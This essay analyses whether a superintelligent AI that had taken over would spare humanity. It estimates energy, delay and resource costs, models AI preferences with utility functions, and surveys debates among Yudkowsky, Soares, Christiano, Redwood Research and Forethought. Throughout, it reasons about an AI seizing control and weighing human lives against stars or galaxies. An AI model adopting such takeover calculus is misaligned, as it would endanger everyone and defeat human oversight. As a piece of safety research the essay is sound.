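A Dyson swarm could let sunlight reach the Earth by leaving a gap in its collectors that follows the planet around the Sun. Maintaining the gap would be awkward because a collector at Mercury's distance circles the Sun in 88 days, while the Earth takes a year, so new collectors keep crossing the line between the Sun and the Earth. In a note on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a moving gap is physically possible but think it would take some effort.

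The AI could instead leave open the whole ring that the gap sweeps out in a year. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is about 0.005 degrees wide. A ring of that width takes up *R*/*d* of the sphere, or about 4 parts in 100,000. That is nearly 100,000 times as much as the moving gap takes up.

But both figures are too low, because they treat the Sun as a point of light. Seen from the Earth, the Sun is a disc half a degree wide, and a collector that covers any part of it blocks some of our light. A gap at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across to leave the whole disc visible. That is 14 parts in a million of the sphere's area, and a ring of the same width would take up 0.7%. The ring would also be hard to keep empty, because every ordinary orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit twice.

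A better design might have each collector turn edge-on while it passes in front of the Earth. Each collector would lose about seven minutes of work a year on average. Most of the light that came through the gap would miss the Earth, and the AI could catch it with more collectors further out. With these extra collectors, the AI would still give up only 4.5 parts in ten billion of the energy, but without them it would lose about 30,000 times as much.

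### Heat from the swarm

Even with a perfect gap, the Earth might become too hot, because it would receive the swarm's infrared radiation as well as sunlight. A swarm inside the Earth's orbit that radiated evenly in all directions would double the energy the Earth absorbs and warm it by nearly 50 °C, not counting any feedbacks. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) explains how astronomers could use a swarm's waste heat to detect alien civilisations.

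Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculated that if the collectors were ordinary solar panels, they would have to be further from the Sun than we are for life on Earth to continue, and they would still warm the planet. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, a complete sphere of this kind would raise the Earth's temperature by 140 °C. Peters's compromise was a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which would warm the Earth by less than 3 °C. pv magazine reports that this partial sphere would cover 22% of the full sphere and collect 4% of the Sun's power.

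At the same rate, a complete sphere would collect about 18%. An AI that built only the partial one for our sake would therefore give up 14% of the Sun's output, 300 million times the Earth's share of the sunlight. But Peters did not assume that the builders would try hard to keep their waste heat away from the Earth. A superintelligence could design collectors that release most of their heat in other directions, or put up a screen near the Earth that lets visible light through and reflects infrared. With either, it would probably give up far less than 14% of the Sun's output, though more than if it only left a gap.

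The AI would not have to give up any resources for this until its swarm was large enough to dim the Sun noticeably, and by then it would have an enormous amount. The other losses, which come earlier, are more important.

### Bodies, shelters and uploads

The AI could also keep people alive without keeping the Earth as it is. At 100 watts each, 8 billion human bodies use 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

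Feeding people takes more energy than their bodies use, because growing food wastes most of the energy that goes in. The world's cropland receives about 2,700 trillion watts of sunlight, more than 3,000 times what our bodies use. Food factories that were 10% efficient would need 8 trillion watts. People in sealed shelters would also need air, clean water and cooling. If all this took 10,000 watts per person, about four times the average person's energy use now, the total would be 80 trillion watts.

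Shelters would need materials too. One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay argued that in an economy that was taking the Earth apart, food and oxygen would be expensive manufactured goods, so an AI willing to pay only $1 for your survival would let you die. If each person needed 1,000 tonnes of space habitat, the habitats for everyone would weigh 8 trillion tonnes, or about one part in 40 million of Mercury's mass. An AI that was already dismantling Mercury could easily spare that much. Before then, when it had only a few factories on the Earth, it couldn't build the habitats and would have to leave people enough of the Earth to live on.

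Keeping people as uploads would take even fewer resources. If running one upload took 20 watts, about what a brain uses, 8 billion would need 160 billion watts. Many people would not regard being uploaded as survival. Redwood Research counts an upload as a death unless the person agreed to it or would accept it after thinking it over.

The table compares the three options. The last column gives Redwood Research's rough estimates of the total cost.

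| Option | Power | Share of the Sun's output | Share of reachable resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the Earth as it is | 170,000 trillion watts | 4.5 parts in 10 billion | Probably less than a billionth |
| Keep people in shelters | 80 trillion watts | 2 parts in 10 trillion | Less than for the Earth |
| Run people as uploads | 0.16 trillion watts | 4 parts in 10 million billion | About a trillionth, perhaps less |

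The estimates in the last column are much higher than people's power use alone would give, because sparing people would also slow the AI down. Even all of the Earth's sunlight is only 4 parts in 10³⁰ of what the AI could eventually reach.

### The cost of delay

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so every year some galaxies move permanently out of reach. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this on the If Anyone Builds It website as a reason for an AI not to wait. Ord's paper makes it possible to estimate how strong that reason is.

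The region we could still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year a year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the region loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion of its volume each year, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. About 3 of the 20 billion galaxies within reach move out of reach every year.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
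|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 part in 1.8 trillion |
| 1 month | 1 part in 60 billion |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion |
| 5 years | 1 part in a billion |
| 1 million years | 1 part in 5,000 |

Redwood Research thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would take "more like a month than a year". He also estimated that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. That corresponds to a delay of between five years and about two days, which fits Ord's figures well. Matolcsi's upper estimate of the share of resources lost to a one-year delay, a hundred-millionth, is about 50 times Ord's.

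In absolute terms the loss is still enormous. A month's delay would lose the AI about a quarter of a galaxy, or at least ten billion stars, which is more than one for every person alive. But an AI that wants as many resources as possible would compare this loss with what it could gain in other ways. Ord points out that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made a civilisation's spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion, or improved its chance of surviving until launch by that much. A careful AI might therefore spend years testing its plans anyway, and it might lose little more by leaving people alone during that time.

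Ord's figures depend on the expansion of space continuing to accelerate, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. If it does not, the loss from delay would need to be recalculated.

### How long the delay would be

The weakest part of these estimates is the length of the delay, which neither Christiano nor Redwood Research derived in detail. A simple model shows what it depends on. Suppose the AI's industry doubles in size every *T* years, and that sparing people means giving up a fraction *f* of the industry at the start. The AI then reaches every later stage of its growth

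*T* × log₂(1/(1 − *f*))

years late. For example, if it leaves people half of the world's power stations and factories, it has to double once more to catch up.

| Time to double | Gives up 1% | Gives up 10% | Gives up half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 days | 8 weeks | 1 year |
| 1 month | 11 hours | 5 days | 1 month |

Sparing people would delay the AI less if industry grew faster. This is why Christiano thought the delay would be hours or days in the very sudden takeoff that MIRI expects, which he finds implausible. If industry doubled only once a year, giving up about 6% of it would delay the AI by about a month.

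The model leaves out the Earth's limited ability to shed heat. An AI could use about 100 times as much energy on the Earth as humanity does now while warming it by only 1 °C before feedbacks. It would reach that level after about seven doublings, and most of its later growth would have to happen in space. If it could grow as fast there, it would lose nothing by keeping the Earth cool. If each of the next ten doublings took 18 months in space instead of 12 on the Earth, the AI would finish five years late and lose a billionth of its reachable resources.

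A delay of less than a month is plausible if growth is very fast or building in space is easy. With slower growth, the delay could well be a few years, but the cost would still be close to the top of Christiano's range.

### Impatient AIs

These estimates assume that the AI doesn't mind when it gets its resources. Suppose instead that it values anything it gets a year from now 1% less than the same thing today. A month's delay would then reduce the value of what it gets by about 8 parts in 10,000, which is 50 million times the share of galaxies it would lose. Redwood Research says a very weak motive might not be enough if the AI is impatient, for example if a month's delay would reduce that value by more than one part in a million. A discount rate of only about 0.0012% a year would reach that level.

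An AI might also act impatiently because it feared losing what it had. If growing more slowly for a month raised its chance of being destroyed by one in a million, that risk would matter 60,000 times more to it than the galaxies it would lose by the delay.

Redwood Research replies that impatience makes a takeover less likely. An impatient AI gains less from a takeover if it has to wait for the benefits, and it has more reason to accept a deal with people now. This is a good point about very impatient AIs, but it hardly applies to mildly impatient ones. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a takeover that took ten years would lose only about a tenth of its value.

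Impatience doesn't rule out every way of sparing people. An AI in a hurry might refuse to protect the Earth's climate but still store scans of people's brains, because storing them would hardly slow it down.

### AIs in a race

An AI could lose much more by sparing people if it is competing with other AIs. Christiano explained that AIs as a group gain almost nothing by expanding a few days sooner, but a single AI that is a few days ahead of its rivals may end up with a much larger share of the resources.

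Suppose two equal AIs each double their industry every year, and one pauses for a month to spare people. It ends up with 48.6% of their combined industry instead of 50%. If they double every month, the same pause leaves it with only a third. Fast growth greatly increases what an AI in a race loses by sparing people, though it reduces the loss for an AI without rivals.

The race could also be for the galaxies themselves. If whoever reaches a galaxy first can hold it, and all spacecraft travel at the same speed, an AI that launches a day after its rival could lose every galaxy they are both aiming for, which would be nearly everything it could have gained.

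AIs could avoid this by all agreeing to slow down by the same amount. Each would then keep its place, and the loss from a month's delay would fall back to about one part in 60 billion. But the agreement would work only if they could check that none of them was cheating. Redwood Research therefore considers a race a serious problem only if the AIs can't coordinate and sparing people would take a substantial share of any one AI's resources.

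Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares did not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage over the others. If he is right, the winner would give up very little by sparing people, although he expects it to refuse to give up even that much.

### What a low price proves

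Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault is meant to show that an AI would need more reason to spare people than the small share of its resources this would take. Multiplying Arnault's $170 billion fortune by the Earth's share of the Sun's light gives $77.18. Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random until he had nothing left, he would probably never pay for the particular thing you had in mind. He could make only about two billion such payments, and there are far more possible things to spend $77 on.

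The If Anyone Builds It website has two similar examples. You could easily keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house, but you almost certainly don't. Most people could afford to give the nearest anthill all the sugar it needs, but hardly anyone does. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI would use 800 gigawatts on people only if it preferred that to everything else it could do with the power.

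These examples answer people who think the size of the Solar System will protect us. But the comparisons with Arnault and the anthill also rely on people who don't care, and several commenters under Yudkowsky's essay objected to the choice of Arnault. He has given about $100 million to charity, over a million times $77, so it would have been correct to predict that such a rich man would spare a little for the poor.

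A defender answered that an earlier version of the comparison, which used Bill Gates, had dealt with this point. Gates gives a lot of money to causes he has chosen, but you are not one of them. Another defender imagined a future AI saying that its many predecessors each had a claim to a planet, and asking why humans deserved one more than they did.

The critics replied that humans are not a random cause to an AI, since we built the first AIs and it has to do something about us one way or another. They also replied that we would be asking to keep what we already have, whereas the person who writes to Arnault is asking for a gift. One critic thought Arnault would probably spend $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. These replies give some reason to think an AI would be more likely to care about humans than about forty-one stones. They don't show that it would care, because an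 indifferent AI would respect our claim to the Earth no more than a stranger's claim to its money.

How much the AI would give up by sparing people does matter once it has any preference about them. If Arnault's fortune stands for everything an AI could ever reach, a month's delay costs it about $3 and a year's delay about $34. Christiano observed that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend much more than that on many goals they care about only slightly. He argued that when sparing people takes so little, even an AI's tiny preferences would decide the outcome.

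An AI that valued people's survival at a ten-billionth of everything it could reach would wait up to six months to spare them, provided it was patient, had no rivals and acted on preferences that small. But when sparing people takes so little sacrifice, a weak preference that conflicts with our survival matters as much as a weak preference for it. If the same AI valued turning the Earth into a datacentre at two ten-billionths, it would build the datacentre, even if leaving people alone meant giving up nothing else.

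## Convert a small concern into a share of resources

An AI that cares slightly about people, and in the right way, might still let them all die. That depends partly on how much weight it gives their survival and partly on how much it still wants more resources once it has a great many. If two AIs give people the same weight, the one with less desire for more resources might give them a galaxy, while the other might not accept even an hour's delay for their sake.

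Suppose an AI can reach resources *R*, and that sparing people means giving up a fraction *p* of them. Let *u*(*x*) be the score the AI gets from using resources *x* for its other goals, and let *w* be the score it gets if people survive. It spares them if

*w* > *u*(*R*) − *u*((1 − *p*)*R*).

The right-hand side is what the AI loses on its other goals. The same *p* can mean a huge loss or almost none, depending on the shape of *u*.

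### Linear returns

An AI has linear returns if each extra star is worth as much to it as the last. If we measure value to the AI in stars, then *u*(*x*) = *x*, and the condition becomes *w* > *pR*. The AI then spares people only if their survival is worth more to it than the stars it would give up.

This AI values its last star as highly as its first, so great wealth doesn't make it generous. A billionaire, by contrast, can easily give away $77 because his last $77 buys him almost nothing he wants. Greater wealth even weakens the AI's case for sparing people, because most of what it gives up by sparing them comes from delay, and a month's delay loses a fixed fraction of everything it can reach. If *R* doubles, the AI loses twice as many stars by waiting, while *w* stays the same.

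With linear returns, a goal can also have a large weight and receive no share of resources. Suppose an AI gets 51 points from each star it uses for computing and 49 from each star it gives to people. It scores highest by using every star for computing.

### Logarithmic returns

An AI has logarithmic returns if each doubling of its resources is worth the same to it. Going from one star to two is then worth as much as going from a billion to two billion. Economists often describe how people value money this way.

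Suppose the AI has logarithmic returns on both its goals. It gives people a share *s* of its resources, with weight *w*, and keeps the rest for its other goals, with weight 1 − *w*. Its score is

*w* ln(*s*) + (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *s*),

plus a constant that depends on *R* and doesn't affect the choice. Raising *s* slightly adds to the score at a rate of *w*/*s* and subtracts from it at a rate of (1 − *w*)/(1 − *s*). These rates are equal when *s* = *w*, so the share equals the weight. A weight of a trillionth buys a trillionth of the resources, however rich the AI becomes.

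A trillionth of the starlight the AI could ever reach is as much as 100 million Suns produce. But nearly all of it comes from other galaxies, and people need protection in the first years after a takeover, so the AI would have to use up most of people's share by waiting. This table compares several weights with the resource requirements worked out earlier.

| Weight, and so share | Delay it pays for | What that would probably buy |
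|---|---|---|
| A trillionth | 2 days | Uploads, if the AI could scan everyone quickly |
| A sixty-billionth | 1 month | Shelters |
| A ten-billionth | 6 months | Shelters, and perhaps a livable Earth |
| A billionth | 5 years | A livable Earth |

The last two rows rely on a rough estimate that Ryan Greenblatt gave in the comments on his Redwood Research post about deaths after a takeover. He thought that growing in space to avoid destroying the Earth would delay an AI by less than three years, and probably by less than one.

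If survival is all or nothing, the condition at the start of this section gives nearly the same threshold. When *p* is small, ln(*R*) − ln((1 − *p*)*R*) is almost exactly *p*, so the AI spares people if *w* is greater than *p*.

### Other goals that saturate

An AI's other goals saturate if its score from them approaches a ceiling that it can nearly reach. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that companies deliberately train AIs to value resources in this way. Its main example is

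*u*(*x*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*x*),

where *x* is the AI's wealth in dollars. With $10,000, this AI is within 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of the highest possible score. Giving up half the money would lower its score by only 2 × 10⁻²², so it would do so to save people even if *w* were as small as 10⁻²¹. The richer it gets, the less concern it needs.

A score that levels off more slowly, like the paperclip maker's bounded one, works too. If an AI with 10²¹ stars has the score *u*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), where *x* is its number of stars, a month's delay lowers that score by about 2 × 10⁻³².

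But the ceiling has to be low enough for the AI to get near it. Some moral views put an upper limit on the value of the whole universe, and Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay about how good the future could be, explains why such a limit can make no difference. If there are a vast number of alien civilisations, ours can change the total only slightly, and over such a small range the value curve is almost a straight line. An AI that wanted the universe as a whole to contain plenty of computers, whoever built them, might have nearly linear returns for the same reason.

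Saturation also doesn't make losing everything matter less to the AI. If sparing people raised the chance of the AI's destruction by one in a billion, *w* would still have to be greater than about a billionth for the AI to spare them, however rich it was.

### One linear goal among many

A real AI may have many goals, and returns may diminish faster on some than on others. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that very rich people would spend most of their resources on the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly, and the same reasoning applies to AIs.

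For example, suppose an AI gets one point from each star it uses for computing, and 1,000 × ln(1 + *x*) points from giving *x* stars to people. Another star for people is worth 1,000/(1 + *x*) points, which is more than one until they have 999. The AI therefore gives them 999 stars whether it has a million or 10²¹. That is about a thousandth of its resources in the first case and about 10⁻¹⁸ in the second.

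If the two goals swap forms, the AI keeps 999 stars for computing and gives people the rest. So an AI that cares only weakly about people can still give them nearly everything, provided that this concern has linear returns and its other goals do not.

Forethought is only partly persuaded that great wealth would make people altruistic in this way. Someone might want more and more galaxies as collector's items, or more and more happy copies of themselves. Today's billionaires also don't give away most of what they earn. Forethought estimates that their combined $16 trillion could bring in about $800 billion a year, while they give about $50 billion to philanthropy, or 6% of that.

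The logarithmic result is therefore fragile, because an AI with even one linear goal can eventually devote almost all its resources to that goal. But a goal can be open-ended without being linear. An AI with logarithmic returns always wants more resources, yet it would still give people a share equal to the weight it places on them. So Yudkowsky's argument that at least one of an AI's hundred goals will be open-ended doesn't show that any will be linear.

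### Rules and factions

People might also survive because the AI follows a rule against killing. It would then choose the plan with the highest *u*(*x*) among those that kill nobody, without comparing *w* with *p*. It would spare people even if that took half of its resources.

Humans often care about how they get resources as well as what they do with them. Greenblatt pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions mainly by the total good they produce, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

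It is hard to decide what the rule should cover. Under claim one, most deaths would be side effects, such as deaths from famine after the AI covers farmland with solar panels, so a rule that forbade only deliberate killing would not prevent them. But a rule against raising anyone's risk of death would forbid nearly everything, including most ways of helping people. The AI would need to decide how much risk was acceptable, and it might then start weighing lives against stars after all.

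Another possibility is that the AI's goals behave like factions that bargain with each other. Suppose a faction that cares about people has a fraction *w* of the bargaining power, and that both it and its rival have linear returns. In a standard model of bargaining, devised by the mathematician John Nash, they choose the share *s* that maximises

*s*ʷ × (1 − *s*)¹⁻ʷ.

The answer is again *s* = *w*. The factions divide the resources as an AI with logarithmic returns would, although neither faction has diminishing returns.

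The factions might do even better if they want different things. In an example from Forethought, one group wants a pleasant society of a familiar kind and another wants as much happiness as possible. The first group can have the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies, and both get nearly everything they want. Similarly, a faction that cared only about people on Earth could give up its claim to distant galaxies in return for a veto over killing anyone. If the other factions accepted, the AI would never have to weigh individual lives against resources.

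Bargaining also makes threats possible. Forethought warns that one party can extort resources from another by threatening to do something the other hates, so a faction that cared nothing for people might threaten to harm them. The factions might not last, either. One commenter on Redwood Research's post thought there was about a 50% chance that AIs able to reason about their own goals would end up maximising only their strongest motivation.

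### A life worth a thousandth of a star

Another reader of the post imagined an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. It would lose 8 billion points by killing all 8 billion people. The reader noted that this is much more than the Solar System is worth to the AI, but much less than the worth of everything it could reach, and concluded that the AI would slow its industrial expansion to keep people alive.

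But the AI only has to choose between people and the stars it would lose by slowing down, not between people and everything it could reach. To this AI, 8 billion lives are worth 8 million stars. Ord estimates that there are between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars within reach, so it would lose at least 17 billion of them by delaying a month. That is about 2,000 times what everyone's lives are worth to it, so it would wait at most about 21 minutes to save them.

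The result depends heavily on how much the AI can reach.

| What the AI can reach | Stars lost in a month | Longest delay it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ stars | 1.7 trillion | 13 seconds |
| 10²¹ stars | 17 billion | 21 minutes |
| 10¹⁸ stars | 17 million | 2 weeks |

The last row uses Ord's lower count of stars and assumes that spacecraft travel at a tenth of the speed of light, which leaves only a thousandth as many stars within reach. Linear returns imply that people's lives depend on how fast an AI's spacecraft can fly, which seems odd.

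By most standards, this AI cares a lot about people. It values each life as much as a thousandth of a star, which for a star of average mass is more than 150 times the mass of the Earth. If people somehow survived until it had spread across the galaxy, it would give up a star to keep them alive. But to accept a month's delay at the start, it would have to value each person at more than two stars.

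"Slight concern" can therefore be absolute or relative. An AI with an absolute concern would give up a fixed amount of resources for humans, such as 8 million stars, however much it can reach. An AI with a relative concern would give up a fixed fraction of everything it can reach. The absolute concern in the example sounds generous, but it amounts to less than a hundredth of a trillionth of the total. An argument that AIs will probably care slightly about people is reassuring only if it shows that their concern will be relative, or absolute and enormous.

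### Peaches and apples

Greenblatt argued in 2025 that even an extremely small motivation would often be enough to save people. He listed some exceptions, such as an impatient AI or one in a race, and thought they had about a 20% chance of applying. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a small motivation would achieve nothing by default, and that an AI would need some special feature in its preferences for a small motivation to have any effect.

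The commenter imagined valuing peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. Someone with those preferences would just eat peaches, and wouldn't buy apples 1% of the time or fill 1% of the pantry with them. Even someone who liked some variety might stop at their five favourite fruits and never eat apples, their tenth favourite. Similarly, an AI that could replace a galaxy with something it liked better would not keep the Earth merely because it liked the Earth a little.

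The commenter added that an AI might choose to preserve the Earth if asked for a quick answer, but not after carrying out a long plan. Suppose the plan has ten steps, and at each step the AI has a 90% chance of switching to something it likes better. The chance that it never switches is one in ten billion. If this is right, a model's weaker preferences might affect what it does far less often than its answers to simple questions suggest.

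Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he meant something stronger, which would lead an AI to allocate between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources to keeping people alive, even after it learned how much it had. He agreed that the number of galaxies at stake could outweigh a preference like the peaches-and-apples one, but he wouldn't say an AI with such a preference cared enough to give up a billionth.

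This reply makes Greenblatt's conclusion safer, but only by assuming more. If caring slightly *means* being willing to give up the necessary share of resources, then an AI that cares slightly will give it up. The open question is how likely an AI is to care in that sense. Greenblatt said that he was not assuming diminishing returns. But an AI that would give up the same share however many resources it turned out to have can't have purely linear returns on everything. It must have diminishing returns, or follow something like a rule or a bargain between factions. He came close to saying this later in the exchange, when he wrote that a superintelligence might well have preferences that were not entirely linear or were not only about the final arrangement of matter.

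His critics thought this unlikely. The first commenter said that caring in proportion to one's wealth describes some human behaviour well, but not typical agents trained by reinforcement learning. Another compared this pattern to human insensitivity to scale, as when people offer about as much to save a few thousand birds as a few hundred thousand. This commenter called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect such a habit in a superintelligence, because the habit would damage many of the AI's general abilities.

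That objection assumes that diminishing returns are a mistake, but they needn't be. Someone who would pay the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000 may not have thought about the numbers. An AI with logarithmic returns can understand the numbers and still value the second billion stars less than the first, because of what it wants. Forethought makes a similar point about the saturating preferences it recommends. They satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, so nobody can exploit the AI through a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Better reasoning would give it no obvious reason to abandon them. Linear preferences are just as consistent, though, so we can't infer from consistency which kind an AI is likely to have.

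A third commenter described another way a relative concern could fail. The AI might want to give people a small share but care just as much about a nearly endless list of other things. If it divided everything equally between 10¹⁵ causes, people would get a thousandth of a trillionth, which is too little even for uploads. People's share therefore depends on how much the AI cares about them relative to all its other goals combined.

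In the same discussion, Greenblatt estimated about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive.

### Priorities too small to act on

An AI might be willing to spend resources on people's survival and still never do it. Redwood Research notes that people and organisations almost never pursue extremely small priorities well when these have nothing to do with their other work, even if doing so would take little effort. Most people would prefer that a stranger's lost umbrella was returned, but they don't set up a system for returning umbrellas, because finding out what to do and remembering to do it takes more effort than the result is worth to them.

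A superintelligence would have much more attention to spare than humans would. An AI with the resources of a star could assign a team as capable as all of humanity to a matter worth a trillionth of its score. It would also keep encountering people as it took over farmland and power stations. Greenblatt thought AIs carrying out a huge industrial expansion might be better able than humans to act on tiny priorities, and called it plausible but unlikely that they would fail to do so.

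But neglect is most likely early on, when it would do the most harm. During a takeover and the first few years of growth, the AI would have limited computing power and many urgent problems. If it planned to look after people once it had time, few might be left by then.

### Whether AI preferences are linear

The best evidence on the form of AI preferences comes from offering models gambles. An AI with linear returns cares only about the average payoff, while one with diminishing returns would take a somewhat smaller sure amount over the gamble. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, which averages 10 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 valued this gamble at about 7.6 tokens, while GPT-5.6 valued it at 10, as closely as the test could measure. The researchers suggest that newer models are more likely to just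 calculate the average and choose the larger number.

The newer models became more cautious as the sums grew. The researchers offered gambles that paid either half or one and a half times an average amount, and they raised that average from $10 to $10 million. The table shows how far below the average each model valued the gamble.

| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | 8% |
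| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

An agent with logarithmic returns would value these gambles at 13% below their average payoff, whatever the stakes. An agent with *u*(*x*) = −1/*x*, which has a ceiling, would value them at 25% below. So at $10 million, two of the models behaved roughly as if they had logarithmic returns, and Claude Sonnet 5 as if its returns had a ceiling.

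This is weak evidence about an AI that had taken over. The models were choosing between imaginary sums of money, and Mikaelson and colleagues point out that the models may have copied human attitudes to large sums from their training data. The tests also don't distinguish an AI that dislikes risk from one that has little use for more money. When the researchers said that the tokens would determine how many extra processors an AI received, several models became more cautious, but GPT-5.6 did not change its choices.

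Developers may be able to choose the form of these preferences. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described an AI character with the saturating preferences that Forethought recommends, and trained four models to behave like it. On a test of risk aversion, these models did about as well as others trained directly on questions of that kind, although they had never seen the format of the test. On unfamiliar kinds of question, two of the four did better than the directly trained versions.

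Forethought wants such training mainly so that people can pay misaligned AIs not to rebel. The AI in Forethought's main example would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of the whole universe. The proposal doesn't rely on these preferences to stop an AI that is almost certain of winning. But if an AI with these preferences took over anyway, it would place very little value on its last few billion galaxies, and even a minute concern for people could outweigh that value.

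That benefit depends on the preferences holding at a scale that nobody can test. Forethought suggests training AIs on gambles worth less than $1,000 and checking whether they behave the same way on gambles worth up to $100,000, but it admits that a real chance to take over the world would involve far higher stakes.

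## Decide whether a little concern is an easier target than full concern

If a billionth of full concern would be enough to keep people alive, one might expect that much to be far easier to instil than the whole. Soares's reply in *But why would the AI kill us?* was that it is almost as hard. He could mean any of three things:

- **Knowledge.** Developers who could reliably give an AI a small concern would already know nearly everything they needed to give it full concern.
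- **Probability.** Among the AIs that developers actually build, a small concern will be hardly more common than full concern.
- **Near misses.** An AI that cares about something close to what people want will leave them no better off than an AI that doesn't care at all.

The argument for extinction works only if most AIs without full concern for humans also lack a little concern. Not knowing how to instil a little concern doesn't establish this, since things often happen that nobody knows how to bring about. Many children are musical, for example, though parents can't reliably make them so. Christiano made the same point about human kindness, which evolution produced without deliberate effort. If near misses were worthless, that would be a better reason to expect few AIs to spare us, because training on human writing seems more likely to give an AI values close to ours than exactly ours.

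### Content and weight

If the difficulty is in getting an AI to care about the right thing, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, aiming for only a little concern doesn't make the problem easier, because the AI could still care about the wrong thing, however weakly.

Let *c* be the chance that training gives an AI a concern for people and that this concern has the right content. Given such a concern, let *a* be the chance that it is strong enough to be a main goal, and *b* the chance that it is strong enough to keep people alive. The chance of full concern is then *c* × *a*, and the chance of at least a little concern is *c* × *b*.

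Suppose *c* is 10% and *b* is 100%. If *a* is 80%, then 8 AIs in 100 have full concern and 10 have at least a little, so claim two is true. If *a* is 1%, then 1 AI in 1,000 has full concern and 100 have at least a little, so claim two is badly wrong. So even if the right content is hard to instil, claim two is true only if a high weight is likely once the content is right.

That is plausible if developers instil the concern on purpose, because anyone who could get its content right could probably also increase its weight. It is much less plausible if the concern arises by accident. Christiano thought that a mind with many messy preferences would have many chances to pick up a kind one, and a preference acquired that way could easily be weak.

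But even in the example where claim two is wrong, people's chances are poor, since 90 of the 100 AIs still have no concern of the right kind. Those chances depend mainly on *c*, which in turn depends on how much an AI has to get right before its concern will keep people alive.

### The fragility of value

Soares didn't argue for claim two in his post, but he referred readers to the orthogonality thesis and the fragility of value. The orthogonality thesis can't support the claim alone, because it is only about which goals are possible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares it to the fact that a gun can shoot at many targets, which doesn't show that nobody can aim one.

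The missing step has to come from the fragility of value, the idea that if a very powerful AI had even slightly wrong values, it would produce a future that people would consider almost worthless. Yudkowsky described this idea in a January 2009 essay. In one of his examples, a superintelligence has every human value except the desire for novelty, so it finds the best possible day and repeats it forever. He and Soares use the example again in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

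The missing value would be hard to describe to an AI. *In Praise of Boredom*, another of Yudkowsky's essays from 2009, points out that nobody minds obeying the same laws of physics every day, but that playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever would be dreadful, even if the pixels changed colour slightly each time. Part of the difference is whether the activity still teaches you anything. A developer who just told an AI to avoid repetition would miss this distinction.

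Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect anyone to build an AI that lacks only novelty. Engineers who could load every other value could almost certainly stop the AI from acting until they had finished. The example is meant to show that a near miss can be a catastrophe, but the outcome is catastrophic only by a high standard. The people in it are alive and reliving a very good day. An AI with every *other* human value would also care whether they objected to the repetition, and would have scruples about altering their minds to stop them objecting. So its remaining values might make up for the missing one.

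Carlsmith raises two further doubts. First, discussions of fragile value usually compare human values with a very different goal, such as making paperclips. It is much less clear what would happen if an AI wanted to be helpful, harmless and honest but had a slightly odd understanding of those words. Second, the same reasoning applies between people. If slightly different values were enough to ruin the future, many people might find one another's ideal worlds almost worthless, and "full concern for humans" would need to specify which humans.

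### Some human values, or all of them at a low weight

An AI that behaves kindly 95% of the time is not therefore 95% kind, and Yudkowsky and Soares warn against expecting it to hand over a respectable share of the universe. They distinguish two things that "partly aligned" could mean:

- **All human values at a low weight.** The AI mostly pursues other goals, but it spends a small share of its resources on what people would really want.
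- **Partial loading.** The AI has some human values and lacks others. It might spend a great deal on things that resemble what people value without benefiting any people.

For example, an AI might acquire drives that observers might call humane, such as something like curiosity and something like a wish to conserve nature. If it became superintelligent, it might pursue its strange version of curiosity without being conscious, and conserve a version of humanity edited to suit itself. Humans might treat nature the same way. Even keen conservationists might remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or give anaesthetic to animals that larvae are eating alive. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI's other preferences would distort any small preference it had about people.

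They then suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI does pick up a preference for "free people getting what they want", strong enough for the AI to devote a millionth or a billionth of the universe to it. They list several ways this could still go wrong. The last column of the table applies Christiano's narrower test of whether people survive.

| How the AI interprets the preference | What happens | Do people survive? |
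|---|---|---|
| It grants every wish, without safeguards | Someone wishes for the end of humanity | No |
| It keeps people apart and gives each a budget for wishes | All but the most careful ruin their minds or lives | At least some |
| It satisfies spite and vengeance as well as love | Pain and cruelty fill the world | Yes |
| It governs by the values of the 2020s forever | People can't outgrow those values | Yes |
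| It steers how people change towards its own tastes | They become something they would not have chosen | Yes, at first |
| It counts almost every living thing equally as a person | It builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals | Perhaps not |
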